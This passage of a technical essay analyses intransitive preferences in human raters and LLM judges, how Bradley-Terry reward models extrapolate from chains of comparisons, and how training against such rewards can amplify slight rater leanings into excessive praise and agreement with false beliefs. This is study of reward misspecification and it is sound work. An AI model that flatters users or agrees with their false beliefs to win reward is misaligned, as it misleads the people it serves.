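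The cycle in the table appears because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Each column adds up to 15, so the answers would tie if the three people's numbers were on a common scale. The three win rates of two-thirds add up to 2, which is the most that consistent rankings allow. People with consistent rankings, however many there are, could not produce a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next by more than two to one.

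*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* includes a simulation that divides a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions produce a majority cycle. Actual raters do not divide at random. Cycles should be rarer on a trait like length or praise, where most people probably have one favourite level. They could be more common on questions where people weigh quite different things, such as whether a story should be funny or moving.

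### Cycle rates among model judges

Researchers have measured cycles in judgements of chatbot answers, but mostly with language models as the judges. These cycles still matter for training because developers often use such models to label preference data.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions. They had each judge compare every pair three times and took the majority verdict, then looked for sets of three answers in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar check on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and varied the order of the answers to reduce the effect of position. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by direct comparison. They presented each pair in both orders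 and averaged the results.

| Study | Judge | Rate of intransitive triples |
|---|---|---:|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |

A judge that picked at random in each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better. The rates are not strictly comparable across studies. For example, Jahan and colleagues excluded triples as untestable when one answer had won both its comparisons, which raises the rate among the rest. All of these judges are also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. In two of the studies, the more capable judge produced fewer cycles, so current judges may well be more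 consistent.

Xu and colleagues also found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate of cycles was 4.0% for a trio of models with large gaps in performance and 8.5% for a trio that performed about equally. When they averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the sizes of the win rates were still somewhat inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In this example, the direct comparison favoured the winner more than the chain implied, which is the opposite of what drift requires.

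### More than noise, but less than a cycle

The usual explanation for cycles is that a judge has one underlying ranking and makes random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. They asked each model to compare every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

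Their test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A should beat C at least 90% of the time. Any judge with a single ranking and independent random errors of the same kind for every item will meet this condition, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. In nearly all cases, the models violated it by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

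That example is a true cycle, but violations of the condition need not be cycles. If A beats C 70% of the time instead of 90%, the condition fails, but A still wins most comparisons. The finding is therefore evidence against a single ranking with simple noise, but it doesn't measure how often judges reverse themselves.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and his co-authors suggested for people. For the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The estimate for pooled human answers to the same dilemmas was about 2.6, which could reflect people disagreeing with each other, changing their minds, or both. Switching doesn't explain everything, because Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, although violations were widespread.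 Violations also appeared for city populations, where a correct order exists and values should not matter.

None of these studies gives a cycle rate for human raters. The dataset of Jahan and colleagues contains 1.3 million human preferences, but they ran their transitivity test on the model judges. Counting cycles in the human labels would not help much, because most of those labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. One comment is labeled better than another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Since the scores put the comments in order, these labels cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters think. The model judges are not a close substitute for people either, since they agreed with the human choice in just under 70% of pairs on this dataset.

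### How false cycles arise

Even a judge with perfectly transitive preferences will produce some cycles by mistake. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right. The chance is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

A judge that is right 95% of the time therefore produces cycles in 4.75% of triples, almost exactly GPT-4o's rate in the study by Jahan and colleagues. Accuracies of about 86% and 81% would give the rates for Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5. These equivalents are rough, because the untestable triples change the denominator and real errors are more common when answers are close. Even so, errors alone could produce rates of this size without any intransitive preference.

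Position bias can produce a cycle even when a judge has no preference among the answers. A judge that cannot tell three answers apart and always picks the first one shown will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. Showing A before C in the last pair would produce a consistent ranking instead. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference changed with the order on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preference changed far less often, and its cycles were more common on instructions where order affected its preference. Some cycles remained even where order had no effect, so position bias is not the only cause.

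Compared with using a random order, showing each pair in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge but slightly increased them for the weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Once its preference for whichever output came first cancelled out, GPT-3.5-Turbo was often near 50%, where almost any remaining difference can decide the result.

Near-ties cause similar problems. *ELSPR* compares them to neighbouring shades between yellow and orange, which look alike until the differences add up. A judge who must pick a winner between two such answers may be little more than guessing, and a few guesses can create a cycle of preferences. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, allowing ties increased both position bias and the number of intransitive results. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

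Raters who guess between near-equal outputs favour less praise as often as more, so guessing has a different effect from Tversky's rule. More raters per pair would help to distinguish the two, since guesses would average out at 50%, unlike a consistent preference.

### Why triples do not test a chain

The cycle rates come from trios of answers that differ in many ways at once. Raters could be judging accuracy in one pair, tone in another and length in the third, so a cycle need not involve steps along any single trait that training could increase.

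The ladder's 11 levels form 165 triples, and majority preferences form a cycle in 38 of them, or 23%. A judge tossing coins would produce a cycle in 25%. The overall rate therefore barely distinguishes the ladder, which has a strong and orderly reversal, from coin tosses, which reflect no preferences.

A low rate can be just as misleading. If all the answers in a study lie within three levels of one another, majority preferences on the ladder form no cycles, because the higher level wins every comparison. Raters who mostly see samples from a single model could look perfectly consistent for this reason. They would still prefer level 0 to level 10 four times out of five, but the study would not include that comparison.

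## What a reward model infers from a chain of comparisons

A reward model gives every answer a score, so it predicts the result of every possible comparison, including those no rater has made. On the ladder, its prediction for level 10 against level 0 depends almost entirely on which pairs raters saw, so the same raters with the same preferences can produce a reward that ranks level 10 first or last.

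### Adding up the steps

Suppose raters compare only neighbouring levels and prefer the higher one 60% of the time. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.405, so a Bradley-Terry model can match all ten steps exactly by scoring each level 0.405 above the one below. Level 10 then scores 4.05 above level 0, which predicts a 98% win rate. When raters compare the two directly, level 10 actually wins 20% of the time, which is log-odds of −1.39. The drift gap is the predicted log-odds for an endpoint comparison minus the log-odds raters actually give, which here is 4.05 − (−1.39) = 5.44.

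Any model based on score differences behaves this way. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that such a model's predictions for A against C and C against B determine its prediction for A against B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so ten steps at 1.5 to 1 give odds of about 58 to 1. The paper mainly concerns near-certain preferences, where tiny errors have large effects. If C beats B only 2% of the time, then changing A's win rate over C from 98.01% to 99.99% moves the prediction for A over B from 50% to more than 95%. The ladder has no such lopsided pairs, and its error comes from the number of steps. Ten steps at 55% would give level 10 a predicted win rate of 88%. Ten steps at 52%, a preference few people would notice in themselves, would still give it 69%.

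More comparisons of neighbouring pairs would only narrow the estimate of the log-odds around the wrong value. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the predicted log-odds is about 0.65, which is small beside a drift gap of 5.44.

Including slightly wider pairs helps a little. If raters compare all pairs up to three levels apart equally often, they prefer level 3 to level 0 only 60% of the time, whereas three separate steps would imply 77%. The fitted steps are therefore smaller, and the model gives level 10 about an 86% chance of beating level 0. If raters also compare levels four apart, equally often, the model scores level 10 below level 0. The change is sudden because the invented preferences flip at exactly that distance.

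### How few endpoint comparisons reverse the fit

Now suppose raters compare each neighbouring pair $n$ times and also compare level 0 with level 10 $m$ times. Training settles where each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, a condition that Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes out for any set of compared pairs. Each middle level has to balance its surplus of wins over the level below against its surplus of losses to the level above, so all ten steps come out the same size, $d$. Level 10 meets only level 9 and level 0, which gives

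$$n\,[\,0.6 - \sigma(d)\,] + m\,[\,0.2 - \sigma(10d)\,] = 0.$$

At the break-even point the ladder is flat. Then $d = 0$, both predicted win rates are 0.5, and

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{0.5 - 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If there are more than a third as many endpoint comparisons as comparisons for each neighbouring pair, the slope turns negative and level 0 ranks first. With ten neighbouring pairs, that threshold is one comparison in 31, or about 3% of the data.

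| Endpoint comparisons per 100 of each neighbouring pair | Share of all comparisons | Predicted win rate of level 10 over level 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 33⅓ | 3.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 42% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 32% |

The threshold is low because most of the neighbour data cancels out. Level 5 gains as much from beating level 4 as it loses from losing to level 6, so only the two ends of the chain have a surplus for the endpoint comparisons to overcome. With 100 steps instead of ten, the ratio would still be one third, but endpoint comparisons would need to make up only 0.3% of the data. The break-even point is also the same for a reward that must be linear in the level of praise.

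Correcting the endpoint prediction makes the model's predictions for the small steps worse. In the last row of the table, the model predicts that the higher level wins each small step 48% of the time, while raters choose it 60% of the time, so it gets the direction of all ten neighbouring pairs wrong. For praise, this seems worthwhile, since the endpoint comparison is probably the better guide.

If raters compare all 55 pairs equally often, the order reverses completely. Level 0 wins 68% of its comparisons, level 1 wins 66%, and the rate falls with each level to 32% for level 10. The fitted scores follow the same order, and the model gives level 10 about a 19% chance of beating level 0, close to the true 20%.

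### When a score can fit exactly

The built-in view starts from the fact that preferences can fit a score only if their log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Xing proves that this condition is also sufficient. If raters' log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs, some set of scores reproduces them exactly, and it is unique except for a constant added to every score. (The result assumes that comparisons link all the answers, directly or through others.)

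In the proof, one answer gets a score of zero, and every other answer's score is the sum of the log-odds along a route of compared pairs from the first answer to it. Every route gives the same total, because if two routes differed, going out by one and back by the other would make a loop that did not sum to zero.

A chain of neighbouring pairs contains no loops, so it passes this test whatever raters think of the endpoints. Adding the endpoint pair closes the chain into a loop, and the log-odds around it sum to (10 × 0.405) + 1.39 = 5.44. This equals the drift gap, because a model fitted only to the chain predicts the endpoint comparison by adding up the log-odds along the chain.

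Real preference data have even fewer loops. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, with each chatbot appearing in over 26,000 comparisons. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a thousand answers form 500 separate pairs with no chain connecting them. If the model could set each answer's score independently, it could match every label but would learn nothing from one pair about any other.

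The neural network connects the pairs. It turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the score from that. Answers with similar embeddings get similar scores, so a comparison between two replies to one story affects the scores of replies to other stories. In practice, a chain is a trait that the network represents in much the same way across thousands of answers, and "level 3" stands for all the replies with about that much praise. The ladder's arithmetic applies to the extent that the network treats those replies alike.

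### The rankable part and the cyclic part

When the log-odds around a loop of comparisons do not sum to zero, the combinatorial Hodge decomposition can split the log-odds for all compared pairs into a rankable part, which consists of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which scores cannot represent. The cyclic part goes round in loops and favours no answer overall.

If raters compare the ladder's ten neighbouring pairs and its endpoint pair equally often, the cyclic part is the loop's total of 5.44 divided by its eleven pairs, or 0.495 per pair. Subtracting this from each small step of 0.405 leaves about −0.09, so the rankable part falls slightly with each step. Over ten steps, this puts level 0 ahead of level 10 by 0.89.

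For weak preferences, Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry fit converges approximately to the rankable part, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it, and that the cyclic part drops out of the reward. On this loop, the approximation gives level 10 a 29% chance against level 0, and the exact fit gives 32%. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain why the approximation and the exact fit can differ. If raters gave numerical margins, a complete and balanced set of comparisons would recover the rankable part. With only wins and losses, the model fits probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so balance no longer guarantees that the fit will separate the rankable and cyclic parts exactly.

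The size of the cyclic part also depends on the pairs. One way to measure it is as a share of the sum of squared log-odds:

| Pairs compared | Predicted win rate of level 10 over level 0 | Cyclic share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neighbours only | 98% | 0% |
| Neighbours and endpoints equally | 32% | 75% |
| All 55 pairs equally | 19% | 35% |

Asking how cyclic people's preferences are has no single answer, even for raters whose preferences never change.

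Okahara and colleagues also separate cycles made up of three-answer loops, or triangles, from longer loops that can't be broken down into triangles. In the loop of neighbours and endpoints, no three levels have all been compared with one another, so the whole cyclic part is of the longer kind, and a researcher looking for intransitive triples would have none to count. If raters compare all 55 pairs, every loop breaks down into triangles that the researcher can count.

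Xing measured the cyclic share in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After removing ties and sparsely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single score and only chance produced cycles. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win. The excess may also come from pooling votes across many prompts and people.

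The single score fitted well on average, with a loss of only 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was sampling noise. This gives the resistance view some support, but less than it appears to, because the average mostly reflects the pairs that raters see most often. If the ladder's data contained one endpoint comparison for every 100 of each neighbouring pair, the average loss would be 0.0038 bits, about the same as in the Arena. The model would still give level 10 a 98% chance of winning the endpoint comparison, which it would lose four times out of five.

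### Wrong order without a cycle

A reward can put answers in the wrong order even when the majority preferences form no cycle. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst. For one choice of the example's scale, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C about 60%, and B beats C about 88%, so the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if raters compare the three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

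The example illustrates the effect of limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default lean plus the product of the difference in considered value and the attention the rater gives to that difference. A's advantage over C is large but hard to notice, perhaps because C is fluent and subtly misleading. A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good or that raters missed the difference. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score.

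A reversal like the ladder's could arise in the same model. Suppose each extra level of praise lowers a reply's considered value by 0.18 because the reply becomes less candid. Raters don't notice the loss between neighbouring levels, but it is obvious to them between levels 0 and 10. Suppose they also lean towards the warmer reply by 0.405, however far apart the levels are. They would then choose the higher level 60% of the time at each step and 20% of the time at the endpoints, as on the ladder. This resembles Tversky's gambles, in which the shaded circles hid small changes in the chance of winning.

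If reversals arise in this way, the endpoint comparison is the more trustworthy one, but the choices alone cannot establish that. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of considered values can explain the same choices, so a larger network or more labels would not help. Other measurements, such as response times, might. In a perceptual experiment with 25 people and 31,854 choices between rotated bars, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times were informative, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times may not track differences as closely when people compare long answers.

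### How sampling changes the ranking

Developers don't usually choose pairs by their distance along a trait. They sample answers from a model, and the model determines which answers meet. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out the consequences for identity preference optimisation (IPO), the method that trains a policy on pairwise win probabilities. They assume that both answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution, in which answer $j$ has probability $\mu_j$. The trained policy is then

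$$\pi(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\text{optimisation pressure} \times \sum_j \mu_j\, P(i \text{ beats } j)\Big).$$

The sum is answer $i$'s average win rate against the sampled answers, so IPO raises answers in order of that average. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same data gives the same order, since it matches each answer's average win rate.

Sampling can change which of Xing's three answers comes first. If most sampled answers are copies of C, B comes first, because it beats C 88% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. If most are copies of B, A comes first. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of answers above two, there are preferences with no cycles for which a suitable choice of sampling puts the best answer in any position except last. No fixed sampling distribution avoids such errors for all preferences. If one answer beats all the others, some distribution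 puts it first, but finding one takes some knowledge of the preferences that the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

Sampling cannot change the order if preferences get stronger with distance. Specifically, when A is preferred to B and B to C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition, but the model judges that Chawla and colleagues tested mostly did not, so sampling could matter when such judges label the data.

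On the ladder, these formulas give level 0 a higher average win rate than level 10 for any choice of $\mu$, the mix of answers the model produces. This is because level 0 has a better win rate than level 10 against each of the eleven levels, counting a reply's win rate against a copy of itself as 50%. For example, level 0 beats level 9 80% of the time, while level 10 beats level 9 only 60% of the time. The result depends on raters disliking large jumps more strongly than they like small steps. If they preferred level 0 to distant levels only 55% of the time, a model that mostly produced level 9 could put level 10 first.

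So a reversal in raters' preferences is not enough to support the built-in view. The reward could be wrong if the answers in each pair are matched for similarity, as in the chain of neighbours, a case that the analysis of Chen and colleagues does not cover. It is more likely to be wrong because the model produces almost no answers above level 3. The formula assumes that every answer appears often enough for its win rate to be estimated, but a real dataset of a few hundred thousand comparisons might not contain a single reply like level 10. The network would then score such a reply by extrapolating a trend that rises from level 0 to level 3.

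Chen and colleagues prove that drawing more of the sample from the better answers widens the score gaps between the top answers, provided that preferences get stronger with distance and meet a further condition on their shape. In a single round, the wider gaps affect only how concentrated the policy becomes, but they matter more when each new policy supplies the next round's answers.

### Labels and question formats

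Counting votes differently can also change the order. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works as well as it does when, in theory, its reward can fail to rank first an answer that beats every other. They attribute its success to most pairs getting only one label, which makes each recorded win rate 0 or 1. If every pair has one label, the fit ranks answers by how many opponents they beat, so an answer that beats all the others comes first. To get the same result when pairs have several labels, they propose replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice.

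Majority labels would help somewhat on the full ladder, where levels 0 to 3 would tie for first place and levels 7 to 10 for last. On a chain of neighbours they would do harm, because each 60% preference would become unanimous. The loss would then keep falling as the scores moved further apart, so level 10's lead would grow until training stopped. Endpoint comparisons would also have less influence, because a majority label records an 80% rejection in the same way as a 60% preference. The break-even number of endpoint comparisons would rise from a third of the number per neighbouring pair to an equal number.

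The argument about single labels is weaker for a network that pools similar answers. If a thousand different pairs each contain a slightly warmer reply, and raters prefer the warmer reply in about 600 of them, the network is effectively learning from a 60% win rate again.

The number of answers in each comparison also affects what a reward model infers. In an experiment in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), most simulated annotators preferred informative GPT-4 answers to concise GPT-3.5 ones. A reward model trained on pairs scored GPT-4's answers higher, but one trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored GPT-3.5's higher. Suppose 70% of people prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three similar answers. Each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise answer gets 30%. A standard choice model would therefore rank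 the concise answer best of the four. The researchers add that the underlying flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs. Still, the example shows that near-duplicates can distort a reward even when the preferences contain no cycle.

### Chains and trees of answers

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares how well reward models generalise from a limited number of labels under two layouts of preference data. In the chain-based layout, the language model writes every answer independently. This differs from the chains discussed here, in which raters compare only near neighbours. In the tree-based layout, the language model writes several continuations of the same opening, then several continuations of each of those, so many answers share their first sentences.

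One analysis treats a reward model's prediction for two answers as an inference along a route between them. Some links in the route are comparisons, and others are similarities in meaning that the network learned in pretraining. Each link adds uncertainty, so a good layout of comparisons provides short routes between most answers. Answers arranged in a tree reduce the uncertainty more than independent answers do when the possible answers are very diverse and labels are scarce. In some other conditions the two layouts do equally well, and in one the independent answers do better.

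Their experiments covered conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 preference pairs for each task and layout. Policies trained with tree-based reward models won 74%, 63% and 58% of comparisons on the three tasks, an average of 65%. GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the trained models, so some of this advantage could reflect its biases, although a separate check against ground-truth labels also favoured the tree-based reward models.

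These results concern noise in the labels. Qiu and colleagues assume that people's judgements come from an underlying reward, so every pair has a correct prediction and shorter routes bring the model closer to it. In a reversal, the total can be wrong even when every link along the route is accurate. A tree would probably still do better than a chain of neighbours, since two randomly chosen answers from it often diverge early and may differ a lot. But all the answers come from the same starting model, so neither layout includes the extreme answers that later training might produce.

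Sun and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that raters compare answers that are relatively close in reward. Their error bounds for neural reward models get worse when one answer is almost certain to win, because small errors in the probability then turn into large errors in the score. Comparing only close answers would omit the comparisons that can reveal a reversal. But level 10 beats level 0 20% of the time, which is far from the extremes where the problem arises, so the advice gives no reason to leave that comparison out.

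### Overshoot

Overshoot needs no inconsistency in raters' preferences. Suppose they like some praise but find too much of it embarrassing, and a reply at level $k$ has a value of

$$u(k) = -0.05\,(k-4)^2.$$

Raters like level 4 best. They choose between replies according to the difference in value, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the differences around any loop of comparisons sum to zero and some set of scores fits all their choices. But the data include no replies warmer than level 4, because the starting model never writes them.

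The value rises from −0.8 at level 0 to 0 at level 4, an average of 0.20 per level. A reward model that is linear in praise will learn roughly that slope and extend it to higher levels. It then scores level 10 1.2 above level 4 and predicts that raters will choose level 10 over level 4 77% of the time. Level 10's actual value is −1.8, so raters would choose it 14% of the time.

Level 10 would also lose to level 0, winning 27% of the time instead of the predicted 88%. Comparing the first and last replies would therefore reveal a problem here, but not always. Level 8 has the same value as level 0, and a policy that stopped at level 6 would have gone past the best reply but still beat the one it started from. Raters shown only its first and last replies would see an improvement.

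Unlike a reversal among neighbours, this kind of error leaves faint traces in the data. The four steps up to level 4 have win rates of 59%, 56%, 54% and 51%, so each addition matters less than the one before. A reward function that could curve would fit these rates better than a straight line and would turn down after level 4. However, detecting the bend at two standard errors would take about 320 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, and an analyst would still have to assume that it continues in the same way past level 4.

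Comparisons beyond the peak are much more informative. About nine comparisons of level 4 and level 10 for every 100 of each neighbouring pair would be enough to stop a straight-line reward from rising. It would then be wrong about the lower levels, but a curved reward could fit all the data.

### When a neural network extrapolates differently

Real reward models are nonlinear, and several of their features could make the error smaller or larger. One is that they also learn from other prompts. If some users asked for comments on poems, and raters compared replies at levels 6 and 8, the network could learn that people dislike gushing and apply this to stories. To do so, it would have to represent excessive praise similarly for both. The theory of Sun and colleagues treats the reward as a single function of the embedding, which allows such transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained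 on mild replies will recover the function for extreme ones.

The embedding may also level off. Suppose each level above 4 moves it only half as far as the level before. A reward that is linear in the embedding would then give level 10 a 55% chance of beating level 4, instead of 77%. It would still wrongly favour level 10, but the reward for going to extremes would be much weaker. Language models also normalise their internal vectors before the final layer, which caps the score, though the cap may be well above anything in the training data.

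Extreme replies may look like a different kind of text to a reward model. The model starts as a language model trained on a great deal of writing about flattery, so a reply that calls a first draft a masterpiece may resemble satire or spam more than a warm review. The reply's score could then fall sharply, but it could also rise, because comparisons among mild replies put little constraint on the score of anything so different. Two reward models that rank every pair in the data the same way could therefore score level 10 differently.

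Developers sometimes want a reward model to continue a trend. The "delta learning hypothesis", proposed in 2025, is that a model can learn from the difference between two weak answers and become better than either. Suppose raters have seen only explanations with three to five errors, and they prefer the one with fewer. A reward that continues the trend will favour an explanation with no errors, which is right even though nobody compared one. The trend has to stop at zero errors, but praise, length and confidence of tone have no such limit. The same extrapolation can therefore make a model more accurate and also make its answers too flattering, long or confident in a single training run.

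## How training against the reward enlarges a small preference

How far one round of training moves a policy up the ladder depends on the reward, the optimisation pressure and the answers the policy produced before training. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for this movement that applies to any measurable trait of an answer.

### When a trait grows

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, $w(y) = \exp(\text{pressure} \times r(x,y))$, and rescales the results to sum to one. The pressure is one divided by the penalty weight, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over the reference policy's answers.

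Let $g(y)$ measure a trait. It could be the level of praise, or it could be 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the trained policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, and subtracting its starting average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

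The denominator is always positive, so the trait grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among the answers the policy wrote before training.

Training against the reward can increase a trait that raters don't care about. If raters like thorough answers but are indifferent to length, average length will still rise, because thorough answers tend to be long and so length covaries with the reward. Growth in a trait is therefore weak evidence that raters wanted more of it.

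The trait also has to vary among the reference policy's replies. If the policy never writes a reply like level 10, that reply's probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the outcome depends on how rare the reply is and how strong the optimization pressure is.

### How much a small lean grows

Training multiplies the starting odds of a yes-or-no trait by the ratio of the average weight of answers with the trait to the average weight of answers without it. If answers with the trait all score 0.405 higher than the rest, which corresponds to a 60% preference, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds by 1.5. A trait that appears in 30% of answers before training then appears in 39% at a pressure of 1, 76% at 5 and 96% at 10. With a 52% preference, it would reach 49% at a pressure of 10 and 96% at 50.

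The growth is also easy to relate to the preference data. Suppose that both answers in each comparison come independently from the reference policy and that preferences are weak. The chosen answer then has more of the trait than the rejected one by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1 - g_2)(2P(1 \text{ beats } 2) - 1)\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1 - g_2)(r_1 - r_2)\big] \;=\; \text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r).$$

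Shapira and colleagues show that, at weak pressure, the trait grows by roughly the pressure times this same covariance. Putting the two together,

$$\text{growth} \;\approx\; \text{pressure} \times \big(\text{average in chosen answers} - \text{average in rejected answers}\big).$$

In the 30% example, about 34% of chosen answers and 26% of rejected ones have the trait, a gap of 8 points. A pressure of 1 adds 9 points to the trait's share. The approximation fails at a pressure of 10, because adding 84 points to 30% would take the share past 100%, a limit that does not apply to length.

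On the ladder, a reward model fitted only to neighbouring levels gives each level a reward 0.405 higher than the level below. Suppose the reference policy writes replies at each level half as often as at the level below. Its replies then average level 1, and about one in 2,000 is at level 10. The last column below applies the ladder's stated win rates to random replies from the trained and reference policies.

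| Pressure | Average level | Share of replies at level 10 | Trained policy's win rate over the reference policy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5% | 46% |
| 2 | 6.1 | 15% | 31% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 74% | 20% |

The change is sharpest around a pressure of 1.7, above which replies at level 10 become the most common. At lower pressures, the reward for high levels is too small to make up for their rarity.

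Suppose instead that raters preferred the warmer reply 60% of the time, however much warmer it was. The neighbouring comparisons, the reward and the trained policies would all look the same, but at a pressure of 5 the trained policy would win almost 60% of comparisons with the reference policy instead of 20%. Measuring how much a trait has grown therefore cannot show whether raters' preference reverses at large differences or stays slight. Finding out requires comparing the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's.

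Published experiments often use nominal pressures well above 5. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used penalty weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which are pressures of 2, 10 and 20. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used 0.02, a pressure of 50. These figures are hard to compare across experiments because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure, and training runs usually stop short of the best policy.

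Best-of-$N$ selection picks the highest-ranked answer, so the size of a reward gap matters only through its effect on the ranking. If $U(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$, selection raises the average of the trait $g$ by $N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, U^{N-1})$. Suppose a trait appears in 30% of answers and adds a tiny amount to the score, and the answers are otherwise so nearly tied that those with the trait always rank first. The selected answer then has the trait 76% of the time with four candidates and 97% with ten. If other qualities affect the score much more than the trait does, the trait hardly changes the ranking and selection increases it slowly.

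### Where averages mislead

Under weak pressure, a yes-or-no trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't. Under stronger pressure, the exponential weighting favors the highest-scoring answers so heavily that a few exceptional ones can reverse the direction of the change.

More pressure does not always produce more of a trait. Suppose every flattering reply scores 1, while 99% of frank replies score 0 and the other 1% are excellent and score 3. Flattering replies score higher on average, so weak pressure makes flattery more common. Above a pressure of about 2.2, the excellent frank replies become common enough to push flattery below its starting rate. Shapira and colleagues use a general version of this example to show the effect.

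Counting wins can also mislead. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet agreeing answers have a slightly lower average score, because a lopsided loss counts for far more in log-odds than a narrow win. With these numbers, training reduces agreement, as the average score would predict, only up to a pressure of about 0.1. Beyond that, training has mostly eliminated the very bad answers, and the mildly preferred ones increase agreement.

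Both examples assume that scores fit the raters' preferences. If they don't, the reward can lean the opposite way from the raters. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and a cycle in the preferences. The average log-odds between agreeing and correcting answers favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. So a cycle can make a reward work against a bias, as well as produce drift. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward must lean the same way as the raters if the raters' lean is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on such pairs.

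### Agreement with false beliefs

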